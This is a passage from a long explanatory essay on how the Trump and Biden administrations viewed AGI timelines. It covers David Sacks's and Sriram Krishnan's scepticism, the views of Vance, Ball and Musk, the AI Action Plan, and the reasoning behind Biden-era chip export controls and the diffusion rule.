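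Sacks also accused the people giving the warnings of bad motives. Krishnan was milder. In October 2025 he called AI safety advocates out of touch and urged them to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Leicht, who wanted safety advocates and the technology right to strike a deal on federal rules, described Krishnan's contribution that month as a "measured articulation of grievances" in *The devil you know*.

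### The "doomer industrial complex"

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get the rules written to suit themselves. A rule requiring expensive safety tests, for example, might be a nuisance for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but put a ten-person startup out of business. On this theory, Anthropic talked about catastrophe because the resulting rules would keep competitors out.

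In November Sacks widened the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced this charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced development. Weiss-Blatt found that a few donors had given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and most of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. Sacks called this "propaganda money" and blamed it for American pessimism about AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the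 United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Many of the groups do depend on a few donors, and this matters because a journalist who hears the same warning from five organisations may not realise that one foundation pays for all of them. But Sacks's comparison of China and the United States can't show that the money changed public opinion, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that ordinary people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears would probably be about extinction too. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and believed in technological progress.

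Sacks had a little more evidence against Anthropic. The company spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, and it backed a California safety law after opposing a similar bill a year earlier. Gizmodo, which collected these figures, found little sign that Anthropic alone had caused the wave of state laws. If spending to shape the rules is regulatory capture, both sides were attempting it. Gizmodo also reported that Silicon Valley companies had put more than $100 million into political groups with a pro-AI message. In California, two trade groups that opposed AI bills, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying in half a year, according to figures reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2*.

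A company can profit from a warning that is true. Similarly, Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital, which would gain from light regulation, but their arguments could still be right. Their background is a reason to check those arguments carefully.

### How good the case was

Sceptics in the autumn of 2025 had a decent case, because people who expected AGI soon had been getting specific predictions wrong. In March Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and by September the software industry was far below that. Kokotajlo had also moved his predicted dates later.

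Models could also solve mathematics problems at the level of a doctoral student and still fail at ordinary employees' everyday work. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggested that the likely gaps were memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but said nobody could tell exactly which of them mattered. Even the measurements that believers in near-term AGI liked best had problems. METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, found in August that AI agents often wrote working code that needed further effort before anyone could use it, because of poor testing or messy formatting. Automatic scoring had probably made the agents look more useful than they were.

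Krishnan also had some reason to use the word "harmful." If AGI is decades away, a government that plans for it to arrive within a few years may write rules for machines that don't exist, burden companies that make ordinary software, and neglect the slower work of getting AI into hospitals and factories. Sullivan and Feldman later made a similar point, concluding that emergency spending makes sense in only some of their eight worlds.

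The argument's weak point was its use of GPT-5 as proof. Transformer's first article argued that the launch gave almost no information about whether progress was slowing, because OpenAI had not tried to make a much bigger model. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times more computing power than the model before it in the main phase of training, and that GPT-5 had not. Under the scaling law that had impressed Buchanan, a hundredfold increase should cut a model's prediction error by about 21 percent, so the law did not predict that gain for GPT-5. Altman said the company had aimed for usefulness and low cost, and the model was very cheap.

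A sceptic could reasonably take OpenAI's choice as evidence that a model 100 times larger was not clearly worth the money, since OpenAI had every reason to build one that was. But the choice shows only that one way of improving models had become expensive compared with others, such as training them to reason for longer.

GPT-5 set a record on METR's measure by completing half of the software tasks that take a person two hours and seventeen minutes. METR's head, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend". A week later, in its second article, Transformer conceded that OpenAI had made a serious mistake in using the name GPT-5 for a modest refinement, since policymakers would now believe that progress was stalling. Transformer worried that the main result would be people like Sacks "having a false sense of security".

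One disappointing release should have changed anyone's estimate of near-term AGI only a little. Suppose an official had put the chance of AGI within four years at 30 percent, and thought GPT-5 was one and a half times as likely to disappoint if AGI was further off than that. After the launch, the official should have lowered the estimate to about 22 percent. Lowering it to 3 percent, which is closer to "proven wrong", would have been justified only if GPT-5 was about fourteen times as likely to disappoint if AGI was further off.

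Krishnan's critics objected most to the word "imminent". GPT-5 was decent evidence for his claim if he meant within six months or a year, because it gave some idea of what OpenAI had nearly ready, but it was barely any evidence if he meant within five or ten years. Yet people in Washington took the narrower claim as a reason to make policy as though AGI were decades away. Even Marcus, perhaps the best-known sceptic, thought at the time that AGI was about eight to fifteen years away, which is not much longer than it can take to plan and build a nuclear power station.

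GPT-5 also came too late to explain the withdrawal of the diffusion rule or the contents of the Action Plan. At most, its launch gave Sacks and Krishnan a better argument for policies the government had already chosen.

### Late 2026 and what the two men said next

By December 2026, Sacks's observations about competition had mostly held up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, and the best open models were only some months behind. No company's public models were far ahead, although the leading companies were holding back stronger ones. The dismissal of rapid progress, however, now looked wrong. GPT-5 had completed two-hour tasks about half the time, whereas the best models of late 2026 often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sacks had described a person prompting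 and checking AI at every step, but models now worked for long stretches on their own, sometimes in large teams. They wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. A rapid takeoff would require AI to do AI research, so the close race so far is only modest reassurance about the next few years.

Whether any of this is AGI depends on the definition. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House until August 2025, was willing to apply the term to an existing model. A few months after Krishnan's post, he joked that it was unfashionable to say that Claude Opus 4.5, used through Anthropic's coding tool, basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI, as Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reported.

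In June 2026, after leaving the czar's post, Sacks partly conceded a specific danger. He told a television interviewer that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In the same interview, he said he was open to evidence of a problem but called AI "the new climate change", meaning an imminent catastrophe that people invoke, with very little evidence, to justify government intervention. He also dismissed fears about jobs by citing one good month of hiring. He made no new forecast about AGI or takeoff.

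If anything, Sacks's view of the other side's motives hardened. By August he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Fortune, 2026). In September he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, setting off new demands for reform, Sacks suggested that the resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

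Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he would leave the White House. He gave no reason but said he wanted to help with some of the large challenges AI posed for the country, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*. In an exit interview with the *Financial Times* on 3 July, he promised that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* quoted him as saying that a company should not need "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", and that such a system was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". Weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had held up a new OpenAI model. Krishnan was defending a principle about regulation, and he neither repeated nor withdrew his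 claim that events had disproved imminent AGI.

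## Other views of AGI in Trump's first-year administration

Most officials in Trump's White House never gave a view on AGI. Sacks and Krishnan argued against near-term AGI more openly than anyone else there, so their view is easily mistaken for the administration's. The few others who talked about very powerful AI in any detail, including Vice President Vance, sounded more worried about it than Sacks did.

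### Vance's Paris speech

Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The United States did not sign the summit's document on responsible AI, although more than 60 countries did, including China.

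But few sceptics would describe AI as Vance did. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that he expected "countless revolutionary applications" and compared AI's prospects with the invention of the steam engine. The comparison implies that AI will be very powerful, but not that its effects will come quickly, because steam took most of a century to transform the British economy.

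Vance was blunter about jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings". That is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI, which could replace many people. However, he was reassuring workers, and later in the speech he claimed only that the "most immediate applications" would mostly supplement human work. He could believe that and still expect something very different in ten years.

He did acknowledge that AI could be dangerous. He said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" and promised to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI that could threaten Americans. He closed by comparing AI to a sabre he had held that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones.

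Vance's case for playing down safety depends on AI being powerful. Falling a year behind China would hardly matter if AI were only a better search engine. The more AI can do, the more a country loses by coming second, and a politician who believes this may decide that caution is the bigger risk. The speech is therefore good evidence of Vance's priorities, but not of when he expected AGI.

### Vance on *AI 2027*

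Vance said more three months later, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Days earlier, on the same podcast, Douthat had questioned Daniel Kokotajlo about his forecast for 2027 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Douthat asked Vance how likely it was that AI would cause a profound economic revolution while Trump and Vance were in office.

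Vance answered that people had predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived, doing somewhat different work. He expected something similar for truck drivers, and agreed when Douthat suggested that this was a prediction of relatively slow change. The analogy works only for AI that falls well short of AGI. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, whereas AGI could do nearly all the mental work in the job, including any new tasks the bank created.

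He was much less relaxed about AI's effects outside the economy. He worried about lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and he thought people might "very soon" live in a world with no cybersecurity, where their bank accounts were no longer safe. "Very soon" was the closest he came to giving a date for any dangerous AI ability. About a year later, Anthropic's Mythos model led much of the government to share his worry about cybersecurity.

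Vance then said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He added that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would.

Marcus later cited Vance's mention of the scenario as a sign of its influence, but reading a forecast doesn't imply believing it. Vance's answer about jobs directly contradicts Kokotajlo's scenario. His answer about a pause suggests he didn't find the idea of uncontrollable AI absurd, because he could easily have dismissed it but instead treated a pause as a real option with a strategic obstacle. Still, Douthat had asked about a hypothetical, so the answer doesn't show how likely Vance thought uncontrollable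 AI was.

Vance was still uneasy about chatbots in September 2026, when he said he saw "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

### Trump, Kratsios and Lutnick

No usable evidence shows when Trump expected AGI in 2025, or whether he thought about it in those terms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from him about breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power". The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an order about his council of science advisers in which he was also describing quantum computing and biotechnology, and the plan replaces both with an ellipsis. When he launched the plan in July, Trump complained about the word "artificial" and called the technology genius. His remarks foreshadowed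 the official change of name in 2026, but he was praising the technology and made no forecast.

According to Platformer, Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He was objecting to a style of regulation, and someone who expected AGI within a year could make the same objection. He also signed the Action Plan's introduction, which promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once" but gives no dates. Introductions to government strategies are usually written in enthusiastic terms, so this one is weak evidence of what Kratsios privately expected.

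In his best-known remark on the subject, Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounted. The argument makes most sense if AI develops slowly enough for developers' habits to matter. If AGI were two years away, the computing power that Chinese companies could use during those two years would matter more than those habits. But a commerce secretary who had never thought about AGI and wanted to help American companies sell their products would probably say the same thing.

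Knowing more about Lutnick would be useful because his Commerce Department had more freedom than Raimondo's. Dean Ball, who worked for Kratsios, described the difference in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave just after leaving. He had heard that White House staff heavily influenced Biden's chip controls. Trump's White House, he said, generally considered such rules Commerce's business and let the department write them.

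### Ball and Musk

Ball was the Action Plan's organising author. Agencies sent comments that sometimes conflicted, and he told Statecraft that "the person who adjudicates is the person who holds the pen". Ball held the pen for most of the process, so the plan is better evidence of one drafter's thinking than most government documents are.

Ball took the graver worries about AI seriously. In November 2024, before he joined the government, he published a roadmap for how Trump's administration could address AI safety, and he still felt "great" about it after leaving. He argued that Republicans respond to big objectives, whereas Democrats have to show each of their interest groups why a problem matters to it. He said much of what worries "doomers" comes down to values and keeping humans in control, which he thought Republicans were ready to care about. His argument was about American politics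 and didn't depend on how soon AGI would arrive.

Ball gave no date for AGI in the interview. He described using AI to simulate agencies' objections to his drafts so that he could prepare for the real ones, and he joked that AI agents might one day let cabinet secretaries micromanage as much as they liked. He was later willing to call Claude Opus 4.5 AGI, which suggests that he had never thought AGI very distant. Ball took powerful AI seriously but did not come to support Biden's export policy. He saw a legitimate case for selling China more chips, as long as the government clearly limited their quality and number.

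Elon Musk held the boldest view of anyone near the administration. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. That month he also put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. The first prediction was too early on most readings, and Musk, who owned xAI, had a commercial interest in the subject. From January to May 2025 he worked for Trump on cutting the federal government, which gave him access to the president but no formal role in AI policy. The day after Trump announced Stargate, a huge data centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, Musk said publicly that the companies did not have the money. That suggests he had little control over the administration's AI plans even when he was closest to Trump.

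### The timeline implied by the Action Plan

The Action Plan never mentions AGI. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* called the omission conspicuous. So did *Trump's new AI plan is necessary but insufficient*, a commentary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, which expressed concern that a focus on near-term innovation left the country exposed to machines that might outthink their creators. The drafters may have left AGI out because they thought it was far away, disagreed about it, or disliked the word, so their recommendations are better evidence of what they expected.

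The passages on adoption read as though AI will change the country gradually. Ball and his colleagues said the main bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, and singled out health care. They wanted places where companies could test AI under relaxed rules, national standards for AI in farming and energy, and more training for workers. Most of these measures would take years to produce results. They also promised that AI would complement workers' jobs and not replace them, but they asked the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", which suggests they were unsure of that promise.

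The infrastructure plans are consistent with almost any AGI timeline. New chip factories take years to build and would contribute little to a race that ended in 2027. Someone expecting AGI soon would want more electricity for data centres, but so would a company expecting more customers. Sullivan had also wanted large amounts of new power while declining to predict how fast AI would advance.

The security recommendations in America's AI Action Plan imply much more urgency. The plan warned that the most powerful models might create new national security risks in the near future, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. It also called for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, and for the government to have high-security data centres for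 military and intelligence work. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular answer, and proposed government research into understanding and controlling models. None of these measures presupposes AGI, but they would make little sense if the technology had nearly stopped improving.

On chips, the drafters recommended stricter enforcement of the existing controls, exploring ways to verify where an exported chip is, and extending the controls on chipmaking machines to more of their components. Ball told Statecraft that the plan took no position on which AI chips China should be able to buy and called only for enforcing whatever the rules were. In the same month as the plan, the administration agreed to license H20 sales. The recommendations are therefore weak evidence that the drafters thought a lead in computing power could decide the race.

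In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, called the plan's proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". The contrast probably reflects how Ball put the plan together. He advised other policy writers to look for ideas that get "different people rowing in the same direction". Sacks could sign a plan to test models for hacking ability without believing in a rapid takeoff, so Ball didn't need to persuade him that AGI was near. The plan doesn't discuss AGI, which suggests this kind of compromise more than a shared belief that AGI was decades away.

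### What stayed from the Biden period

Several of these ideas came from Biden's government, including the voluntary tests of frontier models and most of the chip controls that Ball wanted Commerce to enforce. The plan kept a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. It also kept the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, though officials were to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

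The status of Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum was less clear. Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, and in January 2025 he told officials to review everything done under that order. But he did not publicly revoke the memorandum in 2025. Its deadline for AISI to seek tests of frontier models fell in April, three months into his term. Even if the memorandum remained in force, it may have achieved very little after the people who cared about it left.

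### How complete the turnover was

Almost all of those people had left, including Buchanan, Sullivan and Chhabra, and nobody replaced Buchanan's small group. The National Security Council also lost much of its role in AI. Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised its staff in late May 2025. Ball told Statecraft that "anything vaguely AI-related" then went by default to him at the science office. That office had perhaps 25 or 30 people when he left, and he had heard that it had about 150 under Biden.

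Beliefs about AGI changed less than the staff did. Vance's and Sullivan's views were closer than their speeches suggest. Neither predicted that AGI would arrive soon, and both treated uncontrolled AI as a possibility that competition with China made harder to deal with. But Sullivan included that possibility in his planning, while Vance mostly raised it when an interviewer asked. Ball's views were closer to Buchanan's than to Sacks's. There is no good evidence that Biden, Raimondo, Trump, Kratsios or Lutnick had a belief about when AGI would arrive that could have changed.

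The clearest change was among the few advisers who had both a definite opinion about AGI and a say in strategy. Buchanan, the most prominent of them under Biden, expected something close to AGI within a few years, while Sacks, the most prominent under Trump, thought the idea was overhyped.

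## Whether Biden's chip controls depended on expecting AGI

Doubts about AGI can explain why Trump's government loosened chip controls only if belief in AGI was a reason for the controls. It was at most a secondary reason for the first ones, in October 2022. The officials who designed them believed computing power would determine how good AI became, and a few also thought AGI might be near. But their military reasons alone would probably have been enough for some version of the policy. Expectations of very powerful AI mattered more to the diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited chip sales to most of the world.

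### Computing power and AGI

Someone can believe that more computing power produces better AI without believing that AGI is near. An official who expects AI to do no more than steer drones and sort satellite images would still want China's army to have fewer good chips.

The scaling laws that impressed Buchanan support the belief about computing power much better than the belief about AGI. Suppose two countries start level, and one doubles the computing power behind its best model every year while the other quadruples it. After three years, the faster country is using eight times as much computing power as the slower one. Under the 2020 formula, its model's error in predicting text would be about 10 percent lower. An official can't tell from the formula whether that 10 percent would mean a slightly better chatbot or a decisive military advantage, and so needs some further reason to expect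 the decisive advantage.

Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who wrote *Chip War*, has given the best-known account of the motive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quoted his view that "the real cause" of the controls was a judgement at the National Security Council that progress in AI would depend on advanced chips. The commentary then argued that the toughest controls lose their justification if superintelligence is not close. But Miller's own explanation, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He wrote that officials had closely tracked the scaling laws, and that if those laws held, advanced chips would be an important precondition for building AI at scale.

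### Evidence that AGI mattered

Several of the controls' designers had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, went to the White House in 2021, as did Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* drew on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Some officials said they had been thinking explicitly about AGI. Others had worried about particular AI abilities, such as automated hacking or bioweapon design. Still others had worried about things not directly connected to AI, such as a supercomputer that China's army used to develop hypersonic missiles.

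WIRED also reported that some officials feared what amounts to a rapid takeoff, and that possibility is a strong reason to impose controls early. A rapid takeoff could make a small lead permanent, so delaying China by a year might matter enormously, even to an official who thought a takeoff unlikely.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Biden's China strategy, linked the controls to AGI most directly. According to its history, Biden's officials believed technology restrictions were essential to winning "the race to artificial general intelligence". The technology staff at the National Security Council assumed that AI's abilities would rise exponentially with computing power, so that small restrictions near "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. That assumption goes well beyond the scaling laws, under which each further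 improvement requires multiplying computing power. The staff had settled on their approach by the summer of 2021, after informal contact with the leading AI companies.

In September 2022, three weeks before the controls, Sullivan dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Someone who expected a rapid takeoff would say this, because nobody could know in advance how large a lead would be enough.

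But the reason Sullivan gave was that so many other technologies depend on these chips. He considered three families of technology especially important: biotechnology, clean energy, and a group that included AI, microelectronics and quantum computing. He also praised the recent sanctions on Russia for forcing it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Carnegie's interviews suggest another reason for wanting a bigger lead. Enough older chips would soon match the computing power of newer ones, so keeping China two generations behind would no longer keep it behind in AI.

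Sullivan ran a planning exercise that year on how an AI arms race with China might go, and the possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* Governments plan for many things they don't expect, so the exercise is consistent with his later description of fast AI progress as one possibility among several.

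### Evidence that the controls had other reasons

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the government had justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling" (work on codes), before even considering really powerful AI.

The official text mostly supports him. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes at length how faster chips help to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It also cites China's use of AI for surveillance, military planning and signals intelligence, the last of which is the closest its statement of reasons comes to codebreaking. It mentions China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but does not mention AGI.

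However, Buchanan was saying that the policy could be justified without AGI. The people who pushed for it could have agreed with him and still been motivated by AGI.

Chris McGuire, another member of the staff group, described the range of opinion more precisely in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Some colleagues were completely sure the scaling laws would hold, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". They all thought the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what". He said that if the laws held, AI that could think as well as people would be extraordinarily valuable "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task". So the case for the controls, as he remembered it, covered AGI but would also have applied to much less general AI.

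Estevez, whose bureau wrote the rules, cared even less about the distinction. He told WIRED that whether or not a turning point in AI was coming, military planners would still prefer a Chinese adversary that lagged behind technologically. He did cite AI to win over the governments of the Netherlands and Japan, where companies make essential chipmaking machines, but his pitch that "artificial intelligence is the future" was much vaguer than a forecast.

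Raimondo doubted that the controls could do much, and late in Biden's term she called them "speed bumps" for China. Carnegie reported that Treasury officials expected China to catch up regardless and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, since cutting it off would encourage it to build its own chip industry. These doubts were about whether the controls would work and what harm they might do, and did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

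Biden made the final decision. According to Carnegie, he sided with the National Security Council because he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that he wanted the controls to be "surgical", although he told his team to "go for the jugular" on technological competition more broadly. Neither account suggests that he had AGI in mind.

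### How far to trust the recollections

Most of the testimony about AGI dates from 2025 and 2026, and former officials had reasons to either overstate or understate the role AGI had played in their thinking. ChatGPT had made an early interest in AI look prescient, so remembering that they had seen AGI coming flattered them. But by late 2025 Trump was loosening the controls and his advisers were scoffing at AGI, so anyone who wanted the controls to survive had reason to defend them on grounds that a sceptic would accept. Buchanan's remark to ChinaTalk suits that purpose, though he may also have been sincere.

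The accounts also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different sources. WIRED, The Wire China and Carnegie all describe the same few White House staff, and Carnegie thanked both Chhabra and McGuire for their help. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues that concern about AGI partly drove the controls, relies on WIRED for its account of who designed them.

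Statements from 2022 are free of hindsight, but officials were not speaking freely then either. They had developed the controls in relative secrecy to hide the scale of the controls from China. They also had to justify them under an export law concerned with national security and foreign policy, and nuclear weapons were a much safer justification than a disputed prediction about AI. The published reasons do not mention AGI, but this is only weak evidence that nobody was thinking about it.

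The most useful remark from the time is probably one Tarun Chhabra made on 30 September 2022, a week before the controls came out. At a public Brookings conversation, *Global China* (2022), the moderator asked him about letters that had already restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips. Chhabra said the government was concerned about what some countries might do with such chips in modelling, large language models and weapons development. ChatGPT was released two months later, so he can't have mentioned language models because of its success. But he didn't suggest how capable he expected them to become.

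Some of the group's proposals are even older. In February 2020 Chhabra co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they exported leading AI chips to China. In April Khan co-wrote a paper calling for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May, so neither proposal could have been a reaction to it.

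### What changed from 2022 to 2024

| Date | Main change | Reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment | Nuclear and missile design, military planning, intelligence, surveillance |
| October 2023 | New tests for which chips need a licence; wider geographic reach | Military use of large-scale AI systems; weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons |
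| December 2024 | Limits on advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment | Slowing AI that could change warfare; hindering an independent Chinese chip industry |
| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on AI chips; first controls on model weights | Keeping powerful AI from adversaries who could use it for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance |

The technical details of the October 2022 rule are good evidence that its drafters had AI in mind. Commerce scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it could do per second by the number of bits in each operation. The rule controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips quickly enough. AI developers use 16-bit operations, and Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion of them per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Nuclear simulations normally need 64-bit operations, and the A100 does only 19.5 trillion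 of those per second, for a score of 1,248. Drafters who cared only about nuclear weapons would probably have set the limit differently, and the same rule had separate controls on supercomputers that used 64-bit and 32-bit performance.

Concern about AI also helps explain why the controls covered all of China. Trump's first administration had already restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC for reasons that had little to do with advanced AI. McGuire said Trump's team had used a legal device to keep one company from getting any chips, and Biden's team used the same device to keep the whole country from getting certain chips. Without the group's strong belief in the importance of computing power, which did not depend on AGI being near, Biden's government might well have kept listing companies one at a time.

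Nvidia soon got around the rule by designing the A800 for China, with the A100's full processing power but slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the test of connection speed and added one of processing power relative to chip size. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explained that officials had realised how much computing power weaker chips could provide in bulk. The Wire China reported that officials had argued about the new threshold for months, and that Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other departments refused.

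According to Transformer, important members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which may have made them stricter in 2023. But almost any government would have wanted to fix a rule that the main seller had got around within months, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to use the 2023 test from the start. For this stage, there is good evidence that officials still believed in the importance of computing power, but very little evidence about AGI.

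The December 2024 controls covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work efficiently, and more of the machines used to make chips. By then, Commerce was openly trying to slow China's progress in advanced AI, whereas two years earlier it had mostly discussed particular military uses. But controls on machines work slowly. A Chinese factory that can't buy a machine in 2024 may not lose production until 2026 or later, so these controls make more sense for a long competition than for a race that ends within two years.

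Biden's officials also left a large gap in the controls for most of their term. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could legally rent them from American cloud companies and train models on them. McGuire said this was still allowed in 2026 because Trump's government had removed restrictions that Biden's had added just before leaving office. One argument for the gap, he recalled, was that the United States could always cut off a Chinese company using American machines. Even so, people who were sure AGI was two or three years away would have had a strong reason to close the gap sooner.

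### The diffusion rule

Commerce announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none. Most of the remaining countries, about 120, could buy chips up to a limit.

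Each country in the middle group had a basic limit from 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI already had about twice that many in a single data centre in Memphis. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the limit, and companies that met security conditions could apply to buy more. Large American cloud companies could get a general approval to build abroad only if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

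The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Developers needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries if they had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, several times the usual outside estimates for GPT-4. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best downloadable one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the official announcement of the October 2022 controls, covers only chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, though Transformer mistakenly listed weights among those controls. The date matters because controlling weights implies that an individual model could be valuable or dangerous enough to guard, which is a much bolder idea than that an army should be denied good chips.

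Part of the motive was to enforce existing controls. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* reported a month beforehand that Chinese companies were getting chips through smugglers and other countries, and officials were especially worried about Southeast Asia and the Gulf. But smuggling doesn't explain why the middle group included Switzerland and Poland. A former official described the aim to Carnegie as something like "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". The comparison with nuclear weapons implies that a large cluster of chips in the wrong hands would be dangerous in itself, wherever it was.

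The rule therefore rested on strong assumptions about AI. The best models would have to keep needing huge numbers of chips, or limits on data centres would achieve little. Those models would also have to become powerful enough, by about 2027, to justify annoying dozens of friendly governments. These assumptions concern transformative AI, and AGI in the strict sense would only have made them stronger. Brookings attributed the rule to a belief that superintelligence was close, but cited no official who said so. Sullivan is known to have believed that the government had to plan for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years, and that would have been enough reason for the rule.

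Someone who rejected even that possibility would have had little reason to keep the diffusion rule, but could still have supported the 2022 controls on military grounds. Some critics also objected to the rule for reasons that didn't depend on any view about AGI. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". In December 2024, before Commerce published the rule, Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien warned that worldwide limits would "cede the AI market to China".

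## Why the Trump administration loosened chip exports

The Trump administration's first important decision about chips for China, in April 2025, tightened the controls. A month later, the administration withdrew the diffusion rule. It then loosened the China controls twice in 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026. Sacks advised Trump on AI until the spring of 2026, through both the first tightening and the loosening that followed. His doubts about AGI therefore can't explain every change in the policy, though they may have made some of the changes easier.

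### The decisions of 2025

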